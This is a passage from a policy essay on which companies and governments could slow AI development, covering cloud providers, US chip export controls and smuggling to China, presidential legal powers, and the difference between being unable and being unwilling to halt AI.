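Cloud providers also compete with the AI developers they supply, so they have a reason to keep compute for themselves. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn about its plans from its orders. The staff of the United States Federal Trade Commission raised similar concerns about these partnerships in January 2025. If a provider took capacity away from a competitor and said it was acting for safety, it would have trouble convincing regulators, particularly if it then used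 the chips for its own models. European competition law might be less of an obstacle for Google than for ASML, because Google has several large competitors in cloud computing and a developer would struggle to prove that it couldn't do without Google.

Anthropic is also trying to become less dependent on its rivals. Under its Anthropic Direct plan, it has agreed to pay $125 billion over five-year leases for chips in data centres that outside partners will build and manage. These partners could break their contracts, but most have no competing model that would benefit. Anthropic also needs enough revenue to keep paying them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its total compute commitments at $895.4 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that many of its customers can leave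 with little or no notice. A long outage could therefore drive away customers whose payments Anthropic needs, as well as delay its research.

### Cloud companies as regulators' agents

Each cloud company decides separately which customers to serve, so a developer that loses one host can move to another. To address this, Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. A provider would check who its largest customers are, record how much compute they use, help verify what they do with it, and cut off those that break the rules. It would also protect the models it hosts from theft. Providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long so that they can bill them, and these records often let them recognise a very large training run without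 reading the customer's data.

If every provider had to follow the same rules, a developer cut off by one couldn't move to another. The proposal has a gap when the cloud company is also a frontier developer. Google, for example, would be reporting on Google DeepMind as well as on its competitors. SpaceXAI has the same problem because it owns most of the chips it uses.

The United States government began to adopt part of the idea, then dropped it. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train powerful models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. In California, a bill known as SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify such customers and be able to shut down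 their work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The AI safety law he signed a year later, SB 53, imposes duties on developers instead. Some American lawmakers still want to control foreign customers' remote access to chips, but they aim to hold back China.

A new version would also need a different trigger. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. Cloud companies could instead report a customer's total compute, which is easier to measure and would include the customer's experiments.

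### How long a withdrawal would last

A frontier developer's cloud provider could affect it faster than any other private company could. Suspending the developer's account would interrupt its research and its service to users within hours, and recovery might take months. But if the provider acted alone, the effect on AI as a whole would last only weeks, or about three months if Google switched off all the compute it owned. A provider that kept refusing to expand could hold back one customer for longer, but this would mostly change which developer gets the compute.

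The four largest American cloud companies could do far more together. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle own about 60% of the world's AI computing power. Excluding their chips and those held by Meta, SpaceXAI and owners in China, only about a fifth of the total remained at the end of 2025, or roughly 3 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic together were using about that many. If the four companies had refused to rent to them, the two labs would have needed almost every remaining chip to maintain their computing power, and could then have grown only as fast as the smaller clouds did. Google DeepMind would have carried on unless Google restrained it too. American antitrust law makes such a joint refusal very risky for the companies, so they would probably need a government to order it.

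## The United States government: export licences and powers at home

The United States government has power over the largest cloud companies and much of the rest of the AI supply chain. Since 2019 it has used this power mainly to hold back China. Slowing AI in general would require different powers, which it has hardly tried to use.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of goods, software and technology with both military and civilian uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules and issues the licences. To determine whether it needs a licence, a seller has to work out whether American law covers the item, what category it belongs to, where it is going, and who will use it for what purpose. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules faces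 up to 20 years in prison.

BIS can also restrict a particular buyer or seller. Its Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that nobody may supply without a licence, even with goods that others in the same country can buy freely. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. BIS can act faster by sending a letter to an individual company, because it doesn't have to publish a rule first. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter requiring licences for sales of the A100 and H100 to China, and Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of that quarter's sales were at risk.

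American export law applies to an American product wherever it goes. BIS uses two tests to decide whether the law also covers something made abroad. Under the de minimis rule, it does if controlled American parts and software make up more than 25% of the product's value, or 10% for a few embargoed countries. A $200 device with $40 of such content is at 20%, below the 25% limit. BIS can lower the limit to zero for particular products, as it did for two of ASML's machines.

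A chip from TSMC contains almost no American parts. The foreign direct product rule covers it anyway, because the rule looks at how someone made the product. For an AI chip it works like this:

1. TSMC prints the circuits on a Dutch machine, but deposits and etches the layers with American tools.
2. Those tools are products of American technology. If one of them is essential to production, the chip counts as a direct product of that technology too.
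3. BIS checks whether the chip is powerful enough to need a licence. It multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is $1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$. The main threshold is 4,800.
4. Anyone who ships the chip to a restricted buyer or country now needs an American licence, even if the seller is Taiwanese and the chip never enters the United States.

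A single essential American tool is enough for the rule to apply, even though the Dutch machine is also needed. TSMC obeys partly because BIS could otherwise stop American toolmakers from supplying its factories. The rule's reach therefore depends on chipmakers being unable to get a complete set of tools from other countries.

### Huawei and TSMC

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC kept making Huawei's chips because their American content was below the de minimis limit. In May 2020 BIS closed this gap with a foreign direct product rule written for Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping to the company in mid-September.

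Huawei's phone sales fell from about 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021, and its revenue fell by 29% in 2021. TSMC lost Huawei as a customer, which had provided about 14% of its revenue, but TSMC's revenue in dollars still grew by 31% in 2020 and 25% in 2021. Other customers took the capacity that Huawei could no longer use.

Huawei recovered in about three years. In August 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, and by 2024 its revenue was close to its 2020 level. It also got around the rule. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which Huawei had ordered through another Chinese company. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have good evidence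 that it isn't.

Huawei found only a poor substitute for TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. The embargo delayed Huawei by several years but had little effect on world chip production.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS extended the approach from one company to all of China. It restricted the sale to China of powerful AI chips and tools for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping a Chinese plant make advanced chips, and American engineers at such plants stopped work within days.

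Nvidia repeatedly designed chips that fell just inside the limits. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test a year later. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's computing speed but faster memory access, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

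The controls lowered the quality of China's chips much more than the quantity. Roughly one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B, according to Epoch AI.

### Reversals on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 by letter, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration changed its mind in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia left the H20 out of its next forecast, though its finance chief said H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the quarter if political problems eased. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold about $50 million worth.

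In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing speed, in return for 25% of the revenue. Companies applied to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Defense Department lists as Chinese military companies.

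Few of these chips seem to have arrived. An American official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). About ten Chinese companies had licences by mid-May but still had no chips, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). AlgeriaTech reports that another official described shipments in July as "very few", and that Beijing made buyers first explain why Huawei's chips would not meet their needs. The licence entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

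If every approved chip had been an H200, the approvals would have added about a third to China's computing power. So for much of 2026, the Chinese government held back its own AI companies more than American law did. It accepted slower growth in computing power to give Chinese chipmakers customers, a commercial and strategic aim unrelated to the dangers of AI.

### Data centres in third countries

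Export law restricts moving an item, and a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia doesn't move anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which attaches the restriction to the chip. It filed the rule on 16 November and put it into effect three days later. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chip will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The data centre's owner also needs one if it starts serving such customers later. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

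Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across several that work as one. At a third of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need more than six years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, so nobody could train a frontier model within the limit. A company might still spread its users' requests over many unconnected sites, each below the threshold. The law firm adds that building the chip into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the controls, because no de minimis level applies.

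The same rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer's parent company is American. It gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption introduced after the Ascend affair. It also formally repeals the never-enforced AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to license AI chip exports worldwide.

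All of this depends on enforcement, which the Megaspeed inquiry has raised doubts about. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 because it suspected some of the chips had gone to China. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

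What happened next is in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators in August 2025 to say that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given permission. The investigators declined to meet. Kessler told them to handle the case according to the rules, but Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. The two departments say only that Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) finds no public charges, and reports that Singapore asked for American help in September 2025 and complained of receiving little. In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling,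 insiders say* (2026) quoted an insider saying that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce".

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December he told senators that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and argues that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

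### China's computing power

China gets computing power in several ways, and estimates of them are rough. The table adds up separate ones, in H100 equivalents.

| Source of computing power | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned chips, not smuggled | about 1.0 million | End of 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | End of 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | about 1.0 million | 2026 |
| Total | about 2.7 million | |

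The figure for Chinese-owned chips is 5% of the world's 20 million. The smuggling figure is a middle estimate, and Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate for rented chips comes from the South China Morning Post, as reported by the Russian site ServerNews. ServerNews also gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, which predates the new BIS rule.

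The total agrees with ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which one researcher counted chips and cloud access and got about 2.7 million, while a colleague estimated how much China's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million. Neither shared a number with the other until both had finished, though they admit that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. By the table's figures, more than half of China's computing power is smuggled or rented, while Grunewald puts the share at almost half.

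Other evidence points to smuggling on a similarly large scale. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's data centres, that is about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range but was measured a year later.

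Chinese manufacturers can't yet fill the gap. Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, and even that output depends on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese memory.

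### The gap between models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these numbers might suggest. In November, a group of senators cited estimates that China's best models trail by six to nine months, EconoTimes reports. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper figure, and attributes the gap to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

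The five largest American owners have about 14 million H100 equivalents, five times as many as China can use. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, China would need about 16 months to reach the current American level, roughly twice as long as Chinese models trail American ones. The comparison is loose because total computing power is not the same as the amount used for one model, but Chinese developers are evidently getting more capability than one would expect from their hardware alone.

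Some of that comes from good engineering and published research, and some from distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". An American official told Reuters in November that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Washington has an interest in the official's explanation, because it implies that the chip controls themselves are working.

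Distillation weakens chip controls because it lets a Chinese company benefit from computing power that an American company paid for. It also makes Chinese developers dependent on American progress, just as diffusion makes the follower dependent on the leader in Gan's model.

### The case for and against the controls

Supporters of the controls argue that AI rewards scale and that China can't build enough hardware on its own. Making this case for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.9 million for the United States. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. His statement is good evidence because he had little reason to make American policy look effective.

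Critics answer that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had conceded China to local companies and that Huawei was doing well there, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026). He wants the world's AI to run on American technology, which the United States could then withhold later.

The H200 episode damages his argument. The United States offered China better chips than it had sold there for years, and Beijing chose to protect Huawei anyway. More customers also won't help Huawei much while it lacks memory and advanced manufacturing tools. The critics have a stronger case about the long run. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, and Chinese engineers had less reason to build their own tools before the United States threatened to cut them off.

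The controls have probably slowed China, though by less than one would expect from the difference in hardware. The delay is hard to estimate in months because nobody can observe how China would have progressed with free access to chips. The number of chips China obtains also understates the effect, because a company that rents a data centre in Johor or buys through smugglers pays more and can lose its supply at short notice.

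### Moving compute and reducing it

Export controls can slow AI development in China without slowing it worldwide. If Nvidia is barred from selling a chip to China while chips are scarce, it can sell that chip to another buyer, usually in the United States. Total computing power worldwide stays the same, and American developers have slightly more of it.

The smuggling estimates give an idea of the size of this effect. If BIS had stopped all the smuggling and other buyers had received the 660,000 H100 equivalents, China would have lost about a quarter of its computing power, equal to three months of growth at the world's usual rate. The rest of the world would have gained about 3%, or ten days of growth.

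Other customers took over Huawei's capacity at TSMC in the same way. The H20 is an exception. Nvidia had built it for China and couldn't sell its stock elsewhere, so the April 2025 letter wasted memory and wafers that could have gone into other chips. A sales ban also reduces output when chipmakers have spare capacity and no other buyers, but AI chipmakers haven't been in that position for some time.

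Controls on manufacturing equipment have a larger effect, because a tool makes chips for years. If a Chinese plant never gets an advanced etching machine, the world loses every chip that machine would have made. American, Dutch and Japanese controls on tools are probably the main reason Huawei makes so few AI chips, and the loss grows each year. The controls reduce the world's total supply of chips less when the toolmaker is also short of capacity. ASML expects to sell every EUV machine it can build in 2027 and 2028, so it can sell TSMC the machines it is barred from sending to China, and TSMC will use them to make chips for Nvidia and Google.

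BIS could reduce computing power everywhere by using export law against chipmakers in allied countries. It could require a licence for every American tool, spare part and service visit to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, and then refuse the licences. Japanese companies make some competing tools, but no advanced factory runs without American equipment, so production would start to fall within weeks or months. The United States would meet nearly all the conditions for leverage, but American technology companies would bear most of the loss because they buy most of the chips.

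### Powers over AI at home

Export licences don't apply to an American company that trains a model in Texas on chips it already owns. Stopping such companies would delay the whole field until China caught up. In Gan's model, a follower nine months behind would need 18 months to catch up, if it relied on copying as much as the follower in the main example. Export controls on China help by lengthening the time America could stop before China caught up.

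No federal law requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. A president who wanted to slow AI without waiting for Congress would have to use laws written for other purposes.

| Law | How a president might use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Expansion Act (1962) | Limit imports of AI chips | Every American developer suffers |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Block foreign deals or imports in a declared emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad |
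| Defense Production Act (1950) | Direct scarce chips to defence, demand information | Congress wrote it to increase supply |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Restrict foreigners' access to model weights | Published models are outside it |

An import limit is probably the most practical of these. TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so American data centres have to import them. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security after a Commerce Department investigation, and courts have rarely interfered. In January 2026 Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips, but exempted those for American data centres. A later president could drop the exemption or set a quota. American companies might then build data centres abroad, but BIS could counter this by refusing export licences.

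The emergency powers act is broader in some ways. It covers transactions in which a foreigner has any interest, which might include foreign investment in an AI company. But the president has to declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from outside the country, which would be hard to argue if the danger was created in the United States. The act also exempts information that people send or publish. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act doesn't authorise tariffs, so the court may also reject other broad readings of it.

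The Defense Production Act lets the government allocate scarce materials and make companies fill defence orders first. An order reserving half of all new AI chips for military and safety work would leave fewer for commercial training, but it would mostly shift computing power between uses. President Biden used the act more modestly, to make developers report large training runs. The government probably could not use it to forbid training outright, because the act's purpose is to secure goods and services for national defence.

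In February 2026 the Trump administration's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its model, Claude. He then labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain instead. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked that action in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related one in April. The dispute is a warning that a government could use these powers to loosen restraints on AI as well as to tighten them.

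Under export law, giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology counts as an export to that person's country, even inside an American laboratory. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a control category for the weights of advanced models, the numbers that make up a trained system. If BIS had enforced it strictly, laboratories would have needed licences for many of their own researchers. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule deleted the category, so the government has given up the most direct control it had over finished models.

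### The government as gatekeeper since Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for almost two decades. According to Axios, the disclosure pushed the administration into an "unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper".

Most of the gatekeeping was informal. Anthropic had chosen to limit Mythos to selected organisations that would use it to repair their software. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of April that White House officials objected when the company proposed to admit about 70 more. In May the Commerce Department's AI testing centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. It had earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements are voluntary, but a company that depends on the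 government for contracts, export licences and power-plant permits might hesitate to ignore an official's objection.

Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with additional safeguards, on 9 June, so the public waited nine weeks. The wait was mainly Anthropic's choice. It delayed public use but not research, because Anthropic's staff could keep working with the model and training its successors.

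Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since told reporters that he discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. The president's refusal in September to put "brakes" on AI suggests that he was not persuaded. So far the administration has influenced who gets a dangerous model and when, but has left the pace of training to the companies.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

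By law, the Commerce Department decides on export licences and consults the Defense, State and Energy departments, which can appeal to the president. In practice, authority shifts between agencies. On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a proposal to blacklist Megaspeed that "Commerce has the pen", according to Public Trust Tracker. Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new data-centre rule. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over how to regulate overseas chip sales.

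The president can override all of them. The rule came out as he left for a summit with Xi Jinping, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often makes technology threats before such meetings. According to EconoTimes, he told reporters on 20 November that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", a much wider policy than the rule, and added that he hadn't briefed his officials. Chipmakers and foreign governments have little reason to plan around a policy that one person can tighten or trade away within a week.

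Courts have less power over export controls than over most regulation. Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review, so a company has few grounds to challenge a licence decision. A domestic ban would be easier to challenge. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law had given him the power. A developer could use the same argument against a halt to training, and could argue that the First Amendment protects the release of a model as speech. A court might suspend such an order within days, and the case could then last longer than the pause was meant to.

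Congress can investigate, publish records and pass laws. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export act to release the licence figures for China. Mollman and Feldman report that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear on 17 December. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, including a bill on remote access to chips and the MATCH Act.

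Both parties support tighter controls on China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, telling the December hearing that sitting out the AI race "is not an option". Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, agreed about China but also called for limits on the "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" at home, and promised to fight for them in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. To enact a law, they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

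In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects the administration to settle somewhere in between. Whatever it chooses, the next president, who takes office in January 2029, can change the rules again. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and a successor could end a pause based on presidential orders just as quickly.

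## Actors who could slow AI but do not choose to

In September 2026 President Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave different reasons for not slowing AI. According to Axios, Bessent said the United States "can't" pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Trump presented it as his decision, writing in a post quoted by Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, "I'm not going to stifle growth".

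If Trump's description is right, at least one actor could slow AI but doesn't want to. That wouldn't change the pace of AI, but it would mean that someone could have chosen to slow it.

### Being able and being willing

Under the conditional analysis, the simplest philosophical account of ability, a person can do something if she would succeed by trying. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace this reading of "could have done otherwise" to David Hume. By this test, the United States can slow AI if an order to slow it would work, whether or not the president wants to give one.

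The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) collects the standard counterexamples. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red candy. He would take a red candy if he chose to, so he passes the test, but he can't bring himself to choose one. The test also fails in the other direction. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses doesn't pass, even though she was able to sink it.

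Two further ideas help in judging what companies and governments are able to do. A trained tennis player with no racket has the general ability to serve, but lacks the specific ability to serve now. A glass packed in styrofoam is as fragile as ever, but won't break if hit. Randolph Clarke applies the second idea to people. On his view, if something would stop a person from acting, and they have no say over it, then whether they act isn't up to them, even if they keep the general capacity.

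"Nobody could have stopped it" can therefore mean three different things:

| Claim about an actor | What happens if it orders a halt |
|---|---|
| It could not | Staff obey, but the pace of AI hardly changes |
| It could, but others would remove or overrule it | Someone cancels the order before it has much effect |
| It could, and preferred not to | The order works |

The diffuse failure stories can be correct as forecasts as long as nobody stops AI, whether because no one can or because those who can choose not to. But the argument that no single actor could have changed course is wrong if even one actor was able to and chose not to. The difference also matters to anyone deciding what to do, because an unwilling actor may be persuaded, while persuading one that can't help is pointless.

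Actors who would be overruled are harder to classify. If a board would dismiss a chief executive for ordering a halt, the choice belongs to the board, which could let the order stand. Some person or body can still make that choice unless it ultimately rests with thousands of shareholders or millions of voters, none of whom can decide alone.

### A chief executive who orders a halt

Dutch law requires ASML's directors to serve the company and its business, including its employees, shareholders and other interested parties. A supervisory board appoints and dismisses the executives. Shareholders can't fire the chief executive directly, but they can dismiss the whole supervisory board by a majority vote representing at least a third of the shares. They can also go to the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that suspended Nexperia's chief executive.

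That court doesn't always side with investors. In 2017 the paint maker AkzoNobel refused to discuss a takeover despite pressure from many of its shareholders, and the court declined to help a group led by the fund Elliott remove the company's chairman. So a Dutch board may go against its shareholders' wishes to pursue a strategy. Halting the company's main product would be harder to defend, because it would hurt employees and suppliers, whose interests the law also protects.

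Many large American companies fall under Delaware law, and judges there rarely second-guess a decision that directors make in good faith, with adequate information and no personal stake. Directors are safe if they build less because they fear a glut, but less safe if they announce that they are giving up profit for humanity's sake. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that craigslist's two controlling shareholders had adopted to protect its community-minded culture. The judge ruled that a for-profit company can't openly pursue a policy of not increasing its value for shareholders.

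A company can give up sales for a principle if it also has a business reason. The American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in 2014, giving up about $2 billion in yearly sales, and said cigarettes conflicted with its health-care business. But tobacco brought in under 2% of CVS's revenue, whereas AI chips bring in most of Nvidia's.

Investors are less patient when profits fall. Danone's chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, persuaded shareholders in 2020 to write social and environmental goals into the food company's statutes. Nine months later the board removed him, after two investment funds complained about weak returns.

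OpenAI's directors ran a non-profit with a duty to humanity, and no shareholders could dismiss them. In November 2023 they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Emmett Shear, whom they soon chose as his interim replacement, had said in September that if AI was moving at a speed of ten, he would aim for one or two. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

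The episode tested the directors' independence but not their ability to halt AI work, since they had not ordered a slowdown. Freedom from shareholders clearly wasn't enough to protect that independence while staff could leave for a rich partner. Still, the directors gave employees almost no explanation, and a board that had prepared its case might have held on.

A few owners are very hard to remove. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of those at Alphabet, Google's parent. Page and Brin could switch off Google's chips but prefer not to. Minority shareholders could sue them if they did, but nobody could outvote them. The industry would then replace the lost computing power in about three months.

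Governments have sometimes ordered reluctant companies to keep supplying a customer. In January 2001 gas producers wanted to stop selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility that was running out of money. President Clinton used emergency powers, including the Defense Production Act, to make them continue, and President Bush extended the order into February.

After Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the administration cancelled its Pentagon contract and OpenAI took it up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*. Free Press Journal's *AI Rivals Unite* reports that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Anthropic's lawsuit. A government that depended on ASML or TSMC would have no alternative supplier, so it would have more reason to compel the company to cooperate.

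Most chief executives of AI companies never find out whether anyone would overrule a decision to slow down, because they don't try to. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt described a man who decides for his own reasons to do something, unaware that someone else would have forced him to do it if he had wavered. Frankfurt thought the man was still responsible, even though he couldn't have done otherwise, because the other person played no part in his decision. Similarly, a chief executive who wants to expand can't blame the board for that choice, even if it would have blocked a slowdown.

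### Presidents and ministers

A Dutch minister or an American commerce secretary could start a halt, but others could quickly end it. The minister would need the cabinet's support to refuse ASML's export licences and could lose the confidence of parliament. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time.

A head of government has more freedom to act. Within days of the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. She had extended the working lives of German reactors the year before. A court later ruled one of the shutdowns unlawful, and the state eventually agreed to pay power companies about €2.4 billion over the nuclear exit. But the reactors never restarted, and Merkel stayed in office for another decade. President Obama also halted deep-water drilling after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil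 spill. A judge blocked the order within four weeks, but the administration issued a new one three weeks later, which lasted until October.

Obama and Merkel both acted after highly visible disasters. The diffuse failure stories contain no such disaster, so a leader would have less reason to stop and less public support for stopping. This makes a president less willing to act, but one who became convinced of the danger early would have the same legal powers.

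Bessent's "can't" seems to mean "could, but would rather not", because he followed it with a reason for not pausing. People use the word the same way when they say "I can't come tonight" after agreeing to go somewhere else.

Lehrer's candy example suggests a better defence of the word. Boards pick chief executives who want growth, and voters elected a president who promised to win the AI race. Perhaps nobody who wanted to stop could reach an office with the power to do it, which would make the people in those offices like the man who can't choose red candy. Such selection probably explains much of what leaders want. But Merkel's support for nuclear power responded to reasons, unlike the man's aversion to red candy.

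### What the suppliers' leaders have said

In August 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but by mid-September he put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). At a San Francisco conference that month, Huang urged acceleration while Anthropic's Dario Amodei renewed his call for a slowdown (Abril, 2026, *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia’s urges acceleration*). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes him calling fears about AI "not grounded on science".

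Huang accepts that the industry should slow down if safety requires it. He told CBS that compromising safety "can't happen", and that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", Hong reports. He thinks the danger isn't there, and he doesn't claim that Nvidia is powerless to slow AI. He also has a commercial interest in not slowing, because Nvidia sells the chips.

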